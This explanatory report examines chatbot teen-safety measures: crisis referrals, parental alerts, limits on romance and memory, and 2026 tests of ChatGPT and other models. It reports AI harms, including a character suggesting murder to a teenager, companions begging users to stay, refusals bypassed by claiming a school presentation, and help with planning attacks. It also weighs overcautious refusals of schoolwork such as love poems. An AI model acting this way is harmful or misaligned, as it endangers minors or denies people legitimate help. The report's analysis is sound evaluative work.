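Meta appears to have changed its approach. In September 2025 it was blocking its chatbots from talking to teenagers about self-harm and suicide and directing the teenagers to expert resources instead, the Canadian station CKOM reported. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says that more than 75 clinicians reviewed its AI's responses to hundreds of prompts. Meta is using their comments to make the chatbot acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly.

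Saltz and Leibowicz give a good reason for that change. A chatbot that cuts off someone in crisis in effect abandons them, which may do harm. The Raine complaint describes the opposite failure, a chatbot that kept the conversation going for months. A good protocol has to avoid both, and legislators have given operators little help. Hanson points out in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that none of the recent state laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

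The chatbot then refers the user to crisis services. Claude displays a banner with local services. ChatGPT shows a small message such as "Help is available", according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. Since April 2026, Google has been introducing a panel in Gemini that lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line in one touch, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection all get their helpline listings from ThroughLine. OpenAI doesn't share conversations with crisis lines, so a ChatGPT user who contacted one would have to explain their situation again.

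ChatGPT's crisis message can read "Just checking in", which was also the heading of its break reminder in 2025. If OpenAI still uses the phrase for both, a teenager who has learned to click past the break reminder may do the same with the crisis message.

The companion service Replika has long relied on users to ask for help. An older post on its blog describes a "Get Help" button above the text box. A user who taps "I'm in crisis" sees a suicide hotline number and a warning that the app was not designed for a health crisis. On a help centre page, Replika tells people in immediate danger to leave the app and call the emergency services. California's SB 243 requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, even if they don't press anything, so a button alone would not satisfy the law.

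California also makes operators publish details of their protocols, so outsiders can compare them. Even JanitorAI, a small character app, now links to its protocol in *Suicide And Self-harm*, for compliance with "CA SB 243". The protocols for Claude, Pi and CHAI all describe detection and referral, as the law requires. None includes a rate of missed crises or false alarms.

### Alerts to parents

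For most products the protocol ends with the referral, but OpenAI and Meta may also tell a parent. OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September 2025, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with Study Hours*. The Raines had sued OpenAI the month before.

ChatGPT's parental controls begin once a parent or teenager accepts the other's invitation to link accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or switch off features such as voice and image generation. Linking also adds safeguards against material such as graphic content and romantic role-play. But most features stay on and quiet hours stay off until the parent changes them, so a parent who links the accounts and never opens the settings mainly gets alerts.

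If the software flags the girl's message, trained reviewers look at it and alert her mother only if they find a serious self-harm concern. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may include advice on where to get help, but contains no part of the conversation. OpenAI warns that this is not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. In July 2026 the company extended the alerts to cover teenagers whose accounts it closes over violent threats or acts of violence, and in August it added signs of disordered eating.

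The girl can unlink her account at any time. If she does, ChatGPT notifies her mother and the alerts stop. This lets a teenager who is afraid of her parents end the alerts, but she can also end them just before she most needs them.

The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose members include OpenAI, tested the controls with a simulated teenager's account in November 2025. It found delays before settings took effect and some exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). The test came before ChatGPT for Teens, so it doesn't show how well the current version works. OpenAI still warns that some changes apply only to new conversations.

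In July 2026, Meta began sending alerts to parents in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada who use Instagram's supervision tools. As at OpenAI, people check every chat that the software flags, but Meta has chosen a lower threshold for alerting parents. It alerts them even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary.

Meta is also building a way to contact the emergency services when an adult or teenage user seems to be at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous year. In September 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police for privacy reasons, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

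Since March 2025, Character.AI has offered parents a weekly email about how their teenager uses the app, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). The email might show that a teenager spends four hours a day with one character, but a weekly summary is no use in an emergency.

OpenAI and Meta currently exceed both SB 243 and New York's 2025 law by alerting parents, which neither law requires. They also look close to meeting SB 1119's rule on imminent threats, which applies from July 2027 and can be met with either a parent alert or a quick connection to a crisis line.

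Critics object that alerts leave too much to families. When Meta announced a similar tool for Instagram searches in February 2026, Josh Golin of the advocacy group Fairplay told Fortune (2026) that the company was "shifting the burden to parents" instead of fixing its products. He also said children deserve protection whether or not their parents have enrolled in supervision. This second point is hard to answer, because a child with no linked parent gets only the helpline message.

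### Missed crises and false alarms

Crisis detection, like age prediction, involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases. In October 2025, OpenAI said that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about one user in 800. A detector that caught all of these people but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise about eight million false alarms a week, or eight for each real case. OpenAI could make the detector less sensitive so that it flagged fewer jokes and questions about history homework, but it would then miss more people who only hint at what they mean.

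The software does worst with hints. Hanson describes pilot studies in which language models responded well to explicit statements of intent but inconsistently to vaguer ones. In one test, a user wrote about wondering about death lately, without a method or time in mind. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

Even a perfect reader of messages could not predict who will attempt suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Hanson knows of no highly accurate method for predicting suicidal intent that can be used on a large scale outside clinical care. California's demand for "evidence-based methods" is therefore difficult to interpret, though operators can still respond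 to what people express.

The two mistakes also do different amounts of harm at each stage. A novelist who sees a helpline banner while writing a sad chapter loses a second or two, so an operator can show banners freely. An alert to a parent about a misread poem could ruin an evening, and it could be dangerous for a child who has been writing about abuse at home. These risks are a good reason to set a higher threshold for alerts and have a person review each one before it is sent. Meta uses human reviewers but hasn't set a higher threshold. Its announcement doesn't include how many alerts it sends or how many turn out to be unnecessary, so nobody outside the company can judge whether it balances the two mistakes well.

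Frequent alerts might also lead to more missed crises. Some people who have been suicidal avoid helplines because they fear being committed to a psychiatric hospital, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. A teenager who learns that a dark joke can trigger an alert to her mother may likewise open a second, unlinked account or stop confiding in the chatbot, and the software can't detect a crisis she doesn't write about.

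Detection also intrudes on users' privacy, even when no alert goes out, because the operator has to analyse intimate conversations and draw conclusions about the user's mental health. Hanson notes that Washington and Connecticut treat such inferences as protected health data and heavily restrict their use, but both states also require chatbot operators to detect suicidal talk.

### Do the messages help?

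Reminders that a chatbot is not human can only correct people who have forgotten this or never knew it. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argued in an opinion paper of 18 February 2026 that many users of companion chatbots already know it and have not forgotten. Laestadius said it would be a mistake to assume that mandatory reminders will do much for people "who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation", according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

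They also describe two ways reminders could do harm. A lonely person may become more distressed if repeatedly reminded that their confidant isn't real. Others may confide more when reminded that no human is listening, although, as the Milwaukee station WUWM explained, what they tell a chatbot lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't measure how often either harm occurs. The two researchers urged others to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026). Washington's legislature settled on hourly notices for minors the following month, before those questions had been answered.

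The most relevant evidence on minors supports the first part of the argument. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed accounts of teenagers' use of AI companions. Users knew that the companion was artificial but still felt guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. The study didn't test reminders, so it can't show whether they would have made users feel better or worse.

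*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of active Character.AI users, recommends making it explicit that a chatbot is not a person and has no feelings, which is roughly what the states now require. But it also found that people who disclosed more about themselves in companionship chats had lower well-being. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right that reminders encourage users to disclose more, the reminders could lower well-being further. The study was observational, however, and unhappy people may have more to confide.

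An experiment could settle much of this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) shows one way to do it, although it is about goodbyes, not break reminders. Participants chatted with a companion and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied either neutrally or with one of five kinds of pressure to stay, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", and participants rated how the reply made them feel. Researchers could test reminders similarly by showing different wordings to different groups and recording who stopped, how long they stayed away and how they felt the next day.

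The experiment's replies also show how easily a character could undermine a break reminder by begging a girl to stay while a pop-up suggests that she take a break. SB 243 requires the reminder but has no rule against the begging. From January, Washington will restrict such appeals to minors.

There is little public evidence on whether break reminders work. OpenAI didn't report in either of its summer announcements how many teenagers stop chatting when they see one. Users could dismiss the 2025 version with a single tap, so it probably helped people who had lost track of time more than people who didn't want to leave. California's time limits, which start in July 2027, will apply whether or not a child wants to stop.

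There is better evidence that crisis helplines work than that chatbot messages lead people to contact them. OpenAI says on its help page that research shows talking to a crisis counsellor reduces distress and can keep people from acting on suicidal thoughts, but this helps only people who make contact. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists as an unsolved problem how to hand over users who don't want a referral and would rather keep talking to the AI.

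Saltz and Leibowicz describe a method that crisis workers use with reluctant people, called QPR (question, persuade, refer). A trained volunteer asks the person directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves, persuades them to accept help, and then directs them to it. A helpline banner skips the first two steps, but under SB 243 an operator can meet its duty to refer with the banner alone. A chatbot could attempt the skipped steps, and one expert whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested giving it that role. An editorial, *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, likewise argues that a distressed teenager's safety depends on how the system behaves in the conversation, not on its disclosures and reminders.

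## How have personas, romance and memory changed for minors?

Between October 2025 and August 2026, three companies went beyond break reminders and crisis banners by changing their chatbots' personalities for minors or removing access to them. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers but restricted the kind of relationship it may offer them.

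### Character.AI ends open-ended chat

Because users write Character.AI's personas, the company can hardly police them one at a time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a newspaper account of J.F., a 17-year-old with autism who began cutting himself and withdrew from his family. His mother, who later sued, searched his phone and found chats with several of the app's characters. One had brought up cutting as a way to cope with sadness. Another suggested that his parents "didn't deserve to have kids" because they limited his screen time, and one suggested that murder could be an acceptable response to their rules. If Character.AI had deleted any one of these characters, J.F. could have kept talking to the others.

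The company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would remove the whole activity instead. The phase-out began in the United States on 24 November, giving teenagers there less than four weeks' notice, and then spread to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

Character.AI replaced open chat for teenagers with Stories, a form of interactive fiction. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) compares it to a choose-your-own-adventure book, in which the teenager picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds. Teenagers can no longer tell a character about a terrible day and get a reply, as they could in open chat. The company also said that Stories would not reuse sensitive content from old chats, so a character shouldn't bring up something a teenager once confided.

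Character.AI kept its characters available to teenagers when it replaced open-ended chat with interactive "Stories". The company wanted teenagers to "continue engaging with their favorite Characters in a safety-first setting", according to TechCrunch's *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*. This may soften the loss for someone attached to a character, or it may prolong the attachment. YPulse reported that safety advocates were unconvinced.

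From January, New York will forbid a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is alive. Australia's eSafety Commissioner notes that Character.AI markets itself as "AI that feels alive".

### Meta suspends its characters

Meta began with narrower measures. After Reuters published Meta's internal rules in August 2025, the company deleted the passages that allowed romantic interactions with children, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. It also said it would train its models to avoid sexual flirtation with minors and would keep minors away from custom chatbots that users designed for sexual role-play.

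By October, teenagers could talk to only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, added in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that Meta had modelled its AI's replies to teenagers on film ratings for ages 13 and over.

A film suitable for 13-year-olds can contain a love story, but the romance is between its characters. A chatbot could keep every line within the same rating and still court the child using it, so Meta needed its separate limit on romantic characters. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, Meta also had to clarify that the association neither rated nor endorsed content on Instagram.

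Mosseri and Wang had promised that parents would be able to block particular characters, turn off one-on-one chats with all of them, and see which topics their teenagers discussed. Meta suspended the characters for teenagers before it delivered those controls. It announced on 23 January 2026 that the suspension would start in the coming weeks and apply worldwide until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

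Fortune (2026) reported that Meta gave no date for the new version but said its characters would stick to topics like sports and education and come with parental controls. The October characters were already supposed to stick to such topics, so parents may notice little difference apart from the controls unless the new ones do so more reliably.

In July 2026, Meta's notice still described the suspension as temporary and did not mention a relaunch. Meta's later announcements for parents were about the assistant. In October, the company brought supervision tools to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can see the topics their teenagers ask about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). The tools are available worldwide and also let parents restrict what teenagers do in the app, according to *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid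 Mounting Safety Concerns* (MediaPost, 2026).

The terms Meta has listed from its settlement with 52 attorneys general would not stop it from bringing back its AI characters. Meta (2026) describes a two-hour daily limit for under-18s across Instagram and Facebook, a block on both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. and an annual independent audit, all pending court approval. Meta does not mention AI characters or the Meta AI app among the terms.

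Minors can also try to get around the suspension by asking the assistant to play a character. A girl who can't open a character called Jake can ask the assistant to pretend to be Jake. Whether it declines depends on how well Meta trained it to do so.

### OpenAI changes how ChatGPT relates to teenagers

ChatGPT has no menu of characters to remove, so OpenAI had to restrict the roles the assistant itself may play. It publishes such rules in the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. In October 2025, before the Model Spec had a section on teenagers, OpenAI (2025) said the under-18 version of ChatGPT reduced sexual, romantic and violent role-play.

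On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, covering users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what they can expect from it. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

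Sources differ on how strict OpenAI's December rule on romance is. OpenAI's announcement mentions only "extra care" with romantic or sexualised role-play. CDO Magazine reported that the models must avoid "immersive" romantic role-play, which might allow a short scene. *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, from the marketing trade site ContentGrip, describes a ban on first-person romantic role-play even when the prompt is fictional, historical or educational.

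In August 2026, ChatGPT for Teens extended the rules from role-play to ordinary conversation. OpenAI said ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, added that it "shouldn't call itself a friend", according to The Next Web.

Suppose a boy tells ChatGPT that he has passed his driving test. Under the August rules, ChatGPT shouldn't reply "I'm so proud of you", because pride is a feeling. A rule against romantic role-play doesn't affect that reply, because ChatGPT isn't playing a part. ChatGPT can still congratulate him and mention how much he practised. Most teenagers would hardly notice the change in a single reply, but it might matter over a year of conversations.

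Emotional dependence is harder to define than romance. If a girl writes that ChatGPT is the only one she can talk to, the reply "I'm always here for you" contains no romance and is almost literally true, since the software is available at all hours. But it also gives her a reason not to look for anyone else. Helping her work out what to say to her sister would fit the principles better, though the best reply depends on how often she has sent messages like this.

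Teenagers can still personalise ChatGPT with accent colours and different voices. Its break reminders also make clear that users don't have to reply immediately, which slightly counters the habits people learn from messaging friends.

Common Sense Media is more critical of companions. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, said in 2025 that they were unsafe for children because companies designed them "to create emotional attachment and dependency". Jonas argues that teenagers will use AI anyway, and that without a teen version they would use a less safe one. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Steyer objects to products whose purpose is the relationship, and OpenAI is trying to keep ChatGPT from becoming one. OpenAI will have succeeded if teenagers who want a companion cannot turn ChatGPT into one.

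### From a written principle to a reply

OpenAI has published part of how a sentence in the Model Spec affects what a teenager reads. Suppose the company's age prediction has correctly put a 15-year-old in teen mode, and she asks for a boyfriend.

OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes how the model's instructions differ by age. For adults, they balance safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy. For teenagers, OpenAI adds protections against harmful topics and encouragement to seek support from people.

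OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command, which gives every rule and request a level of authority to determine which prevails when they conflict. Users can override some rules, called defaults. For example, a user can ask ChatGPT to insult her for fun, despite its default against abuse. OpenAI places the Under-18 Principles among the hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, so ChatGPT should refuse the girl's request for a boyfriend even if she calls it a game.

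A model follows this ranking only as well as its training has taught it to. OpenAI trains its models towards the behaviour in the Model Spec and tests them on sample conversations. The document contains short examples that pair an acceptable reply with an unacceptable one, often for a borderline request. One training method the company mentions is deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written rules before it answers. OpenAI leaves the details of its training out of the Model Spec because the method may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. An outsider can therefore read the rule against romance but can't see how many examples of teenage romance the model learned from, or whether any resembled this girl's request.

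Software outside the model provides another check. OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers around the model, and ContentGrip reports that classifiers scan conversations in real time for signs of self-harm or abuse.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, so some of the August rules may have described a model that teenagers didn't get until the autumn. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may learn the right answer for the wrong reason. If it has only learned to refuse requests containing the word "boyfriend", it may still play one for a girl who asks for "someone who's only mine".

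### Google, xAI and apps built on rented models

Google's protections for minors include keeping Gemini from claiming to be human. This protects children who might otherwise believe it is, but a chatbot can say it is software and still act as a child's boyfriend. A disclosure at the start of the chat wouldn't prevent that either, so Google needs a separate rule on romance or dependence.

xAI moved in the opposite direction in 2025, when it introduced several sexually explicit companions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Its terms that year let 13-year-olds use Grok with a parent's permission. The committee doesn't mention any separate age restriction on the companions. If xAI had none, its only barrier between a 14-year-old and an erotic character was a paragraph of small print.

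In October 2025, OpenAI announced plans to allow erotica for verified adults. This gives the company its own reason to worry about telling teenagers and adults apart, because mistaking a teenager for an adult does more harm when the adult version permits more.

Many smaller apps run on models that another company built, so a provider's rules for developers can affect teenagers who have never used ChatGPT. OpenAI requires developers to follow its usage policies. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also makes them responsible for their users' compliance with the law and forbids anyone to use the company's services to exploit, endanger or sexualise a minor. Those prohibitions deal with abuse, and a chatbot that plays a 15-year-old's boyfriend and texts goodnight, without any sexual content, doesn't obviously break them.

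The Under-18 Principles should go further, since a developer can't override them, but they apply only when the model identifies the user as a teenager. OpenAI introduced age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans. In a third-party app, the developer is more likely to hold the user's age. If the developer doesn't pass it on and the girl doesn't mention school, the model has little basis for treating her as a minor.

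Developers can also use free safety tools from OpenAI. In March 2026, it released six written policies on risks to teenagers, one of which covers romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains how to use them with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download. The developer gives the model a policy and the text to check. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and the developer can use its decision to filter a live conversation or review old ones.

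These policies could save a small company a lot of work. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that developers often start from scratch, and that the policies help set a "meaningful safety floor". But OpenAI only encourages developers to use them, so a company that wants to sell devoted companions to teenagers can ignore them.

None of the six policies covers emotional dependence. Everyone.ai, an organisation that advised OpenAI on them, wrote its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance. Dependence is hard for a filter to detect because it shows only over weeks of messages, which the filter may never process together.

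### Should a chatbot remember a teenager?

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to keep its memory for teenagers. In *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter to Governor Newsom dated 28 August, OpenAI calls memory "integral to this safe, age-appropriate experience" and argues that it lets ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise worrying patterns. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, signed the letter. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026), she adds that memory lets teenagers continue a long project without starting again.

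The safety argument for memory has merit, even when it comes from a company that benefits when users return. Suppose a girl asks on Monday how to skip lunch without her friends noticing, on Wednesday how many calories are in chewing gum, and on Friday how to hide weight loss under a school uniform. A chatbot that forgets each conversation might treat the second question as a matter of nutrition, while one that remembers has good reason to suspect an eating disorder. Memory could help detect suicide risk in the same way.

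But remembering a pattern doesn't ensure a good response to it, as the Raine family's allegations about OpenAI's self-harm flags suggest.

The legislators' argument also starts from chatbots' ability to remember users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says that companion chatbots generally learn users' "intimate details and preferences", and that millions of people use them as friends, mentors or romantic partners. It quotes a magazine article by two researchers who warn of an "echo chamber of affection", in which a chatbot reflects whatever the user wants from it. A chatbot can flatter a lonely boy without memory, but with memory it can also bring up things he told it before, such as his dog's name, so he doesn't have to repeat them each time.

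The committee's evidence on this point is thin. One supporter of SB 300 cited a study by MIT and OpenAI that found heavy ChatGPT use correlates with loneliness, emotional dependence and less socialising. That study is about heavy use, and lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more. OpenAI's letter gives no data on safety or learning. Neither side cites a comparison of teenagers using chatbots with and without the memory feature, although OpenAI could run one by turning the feature off for a random group and measuring how they study, how often they return and how well the chatbot handles their crises.

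Much of the disagreement would disappear if operators separated the uses of memory. A company could keep a record of danger signs to make the chatbot more careful, without the chatbot ever mentioning it. It could save a student's history project in a folder that she opens when she wants to continue, and forget what she said about her parents' divorce. OpenAI's arguments support both practices, but they don't justify having ChatGPT remember a teenager's private life in general, which is what worries legislators.

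Schoolwork would sometimes be hard to separate from personal matters, as in a college application essay about a parents' divorce. A hidden record of danger signs would also raise privacy concerns, since teenagers could neither see nor correct it. Still, Meta already separates a record from a conversation in a small way, because it can show parents a list of topics without showing them what their children wrote.

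ChatGPT for Teens includes memory. In 2025, OpenAI planned to let parents with linked accounts turn memory and conversation history on or off, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Memory therefore appears to stay on unless a parent links an account and turns it off. From July 2027, California will generally require memory to be off by default. OpenAI supported the California bill, and O'Leary praised legislators for trying to preserve "responsible uses" of memory.

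New York's ban on using a minor's health information from an earlier session starts on 1 January and will be much harder for OpenAI to reconcile with its design. OpenAI lets eligible U.S. teenagers connect Apple Health and medical records to ChatGPT. The health feature is on by default, but a teenager must sign in and give permission before ChatGPT can read any records. OpenAI might argue that ChatGPT isn't remembering anything because it fetches the records again in each session. If a court rejected that argument, the company would have to withdraw or redesign the feature for minors in New York.

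### What teenagers lose

A rule against romantic role-play can block schoolwork. A student playing Elizabeth Bennet in a school production of *Pride and Prejudice* might ask ChatGPT to read Mr Darcy's lines. Under the December rule as ContentGrip describes it, ChatGPT should refuse, because Darcy proposes to her in the first person. If the rule covers only immersive role-play, rehearsing from a fixed script is probably allowed. A history assignment could raise the same problem if it asked for a soldier's letter to his wife.

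The August rule is broader still if ChatGPT takes it literally, since love poems contain romantic language. OpenAI presumably means language addressed to the teenager, and saying so in the rule would help young writers. ChatGPT could then write a love sonnet for a character in a teenager's novel and still decline to write one addressed to her. Under the current wording, a cautious model may refuse both, and the many 16-year-olds who want to write romance would take their drafts elsewhere.

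Character.AI's users lost more, because Stories replaces their own writing with choices in a structured plot. In a chat, a teenager could turn a pirate adventure into a courtroom drama with two sentences, which gave her practice in improvisation. TechCrunch found mixed reactions among the app's users on Reddit, where some teenagers were disappointed but thought the company had made the right decision. People who post about an app are not typical of its users, and those who depended on it most may have been the least inclined to discuss it in public.

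Some teenagers also lost a place to talk. The California Senate Judiciary Committee accepted that companion chatbots can, at their best, improve social skills and ease loneliness. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, said in OpenAI's December announcement that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance them with human contact. A boy too shy to ask anyone to a dance, for example, might rehearse the question with a character. ChatGPT for Teens can still help him plan what to say and let him talk about a bad week, but it shouldn't present itself as his friend.

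Nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity, according to OpenAI figures cited by O'Leary. This suggests that most teenagers won't miss a chatbot companion, but it doesn't show how many also want company, since the same teenager can ask about both algebra and loneliness. The new rules most affect those who do want company, and legislators probably had them most in mind.

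They may also look for it somewhere else. When Meta announced its settlement, it argued that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Meta was talking about social media and stood to benefit if its competitors faced the same limits, but the point applies at least as well to chatbots. A girl who misses her character can try a smaller app with fewer safeguards or open a new account with a false birth date.

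## Do the chatbots behave as promised?

In 2026 tests, chatbots mostly behaved as promised on sexual content. They were much less reliable when a teenager was in crisis, and they often still talked like friends.

Suppose a chatbot agrees to be a 15-year-old girl's boyfriend although its operator has announced protections for teenagers. The operator may have failed to recognise her as a minor and given her the adult version. It may have known her age but had no rule against romance. Or it may have known her age and had a rule, but the model broke it. The first problem calls for better age checks, the second for a new rule, and the third for a model that follows the rule more reliably, so an operator can't tell from a single failure rate what to fix.

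### ChatGPT for Teens

For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026, researchers at the group's Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teen version launched in August and half afterwards. Most of the accounts they used had stated ages from 13 to 17. They rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, the worst of five grades. Under the institute's method, described in Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a severe harm that occurs often enough determines the grade even if the product does well elsewhere, so the individual results are more informative than the grade.

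Some of the worst results came from accounts that were never switched to the teen version. Over many days of testing, accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The accounts may have been too new for OpenAI's age prediction to work well. But the user's age was stated in the chat, and the system that chooses the version either missed it or gave it little weight.

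On accounts in teen mode, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. It did worse in crises. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT left it out more than a quarter of the time. Common Sense Media counted a hotline, a named professional or a general medical resource, and scored encouragement to talk to a trusted adult separately, so a reply that only told a girl to wake her mother could count as a miss. California's SB 243 requires a referral only for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and the prompts covered many other conditions, so the result doesn't measure how often ChatGPT broke the law.

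Parental alerts failed more clearly. The researchers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents and posed as teenagers in crisis for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, yet no parent received an alert. The researchers had run hundreds of prompts over several weeks on two other accounts, which produced two alerts each. The alerts on the account used before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Both alerts on the later account came within an hour.

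Common Sense Media suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. That is plausible, but it is based on only two accounts. OpenAI offered another explanation when it reviewed a draft: parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can reach the parent. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so the delay can't explain every missing alert. The delay is also a problem in itself, because a mother who links the accounts one evening when she is worried about her daughter may get no alert that evening.

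OpenAI's homework feature appeared as promised but didn't stop ChatGPT from completing assignments. The company had said that reminders would steer teenagers towards step-by-step help when they wanted a shortcut. The reminder appeared in 91% of test runs, and ChatGPT then completed the assignment in all 80 of them, compared with about 80% before the launch. The product had no rule against this, and OpenAI had added a "Show me the answer" option.

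OpenAI disputed the assessment and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The researchers concede that they did not measure how often their scorers agreed and could not separate the effects of teen mode from changes to the underlying model. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, during the first round of testing. The assessment is therefore better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved in September than of what teen mode changed.

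Tests from before the launch also found high failure rates. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as three 13-year-olds interested in self-harm, extreme dieting and drugs. They also sent each of 60 prompts to ChatGPT's underlying model 20 times, and 53% of the 1,200 replies were harmful. According to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the study, users could get past some refusals by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* describes another test, in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks and ChatGPT offered help 61% of the time. OpenAI has since added parental controls, age prediction and rules for under-18s, but the tests used different prompts and scoring, so their results can't be compared to measure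 how much these changes helped.

### What OpenAI's own scores measure

OpenAI published its first evaluations for under-18s on 6 August in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on testing a new model). The table compares the model ChatGPT had used since June with its main replacement. Each figure is the percentage of replies that met OpenAI's standards.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
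|---|---|---|
| Under-18: self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Under-18: sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Under-18: emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Under-18: gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Under-18: age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Under-18: eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Simulated long conversations, not specific to minors: self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Simulated long conversations, not specific to minors: emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |

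OpenAI chose difficult cases drawn from real use, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT goes wrong in ordinary conversations. The company also says that none of the differences in the under-18 scores was statistically significant, which is odd because the eating disorder score rose from 63.5% to 80.8%. If the test conversations were independent, that rise would be significant with about 50 conversations per model. Either the test was very small or OpenAI worded its statement imprecisely.

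OpenAI's 98.7% score on self-harm and Common Sense Media's finding about missed referrals can both be right because they measure different things. OpenAI's primary safety measure is whether a reply contains something its policies disallow, while Common Sense Media's psychiatrists looked for the help they thought necessary. A kind but vague answer to a suicidal girl could meet OpenAI's standard without giving her that help.

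In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that its next major model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories. The largest gains were again on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI ran these tests with its under-18 protections on, so the conditions were closer to what a teenager would get.

### Missing rules and broken rules

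*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish missing rules from broken ones. It tested 18 models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and other families through their APIs, the connections developers use to build a model into their own products. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. One language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another judged each transcript against 22 safety criteria. The study produced 32,555 conversations.

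The researchers ran the scenarios without added instructions and with a prompt based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. The prompt gave the user's age range and told the model to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, encourage users to seek support from people they trust, and direct anyone in immediate danger to crisis services.

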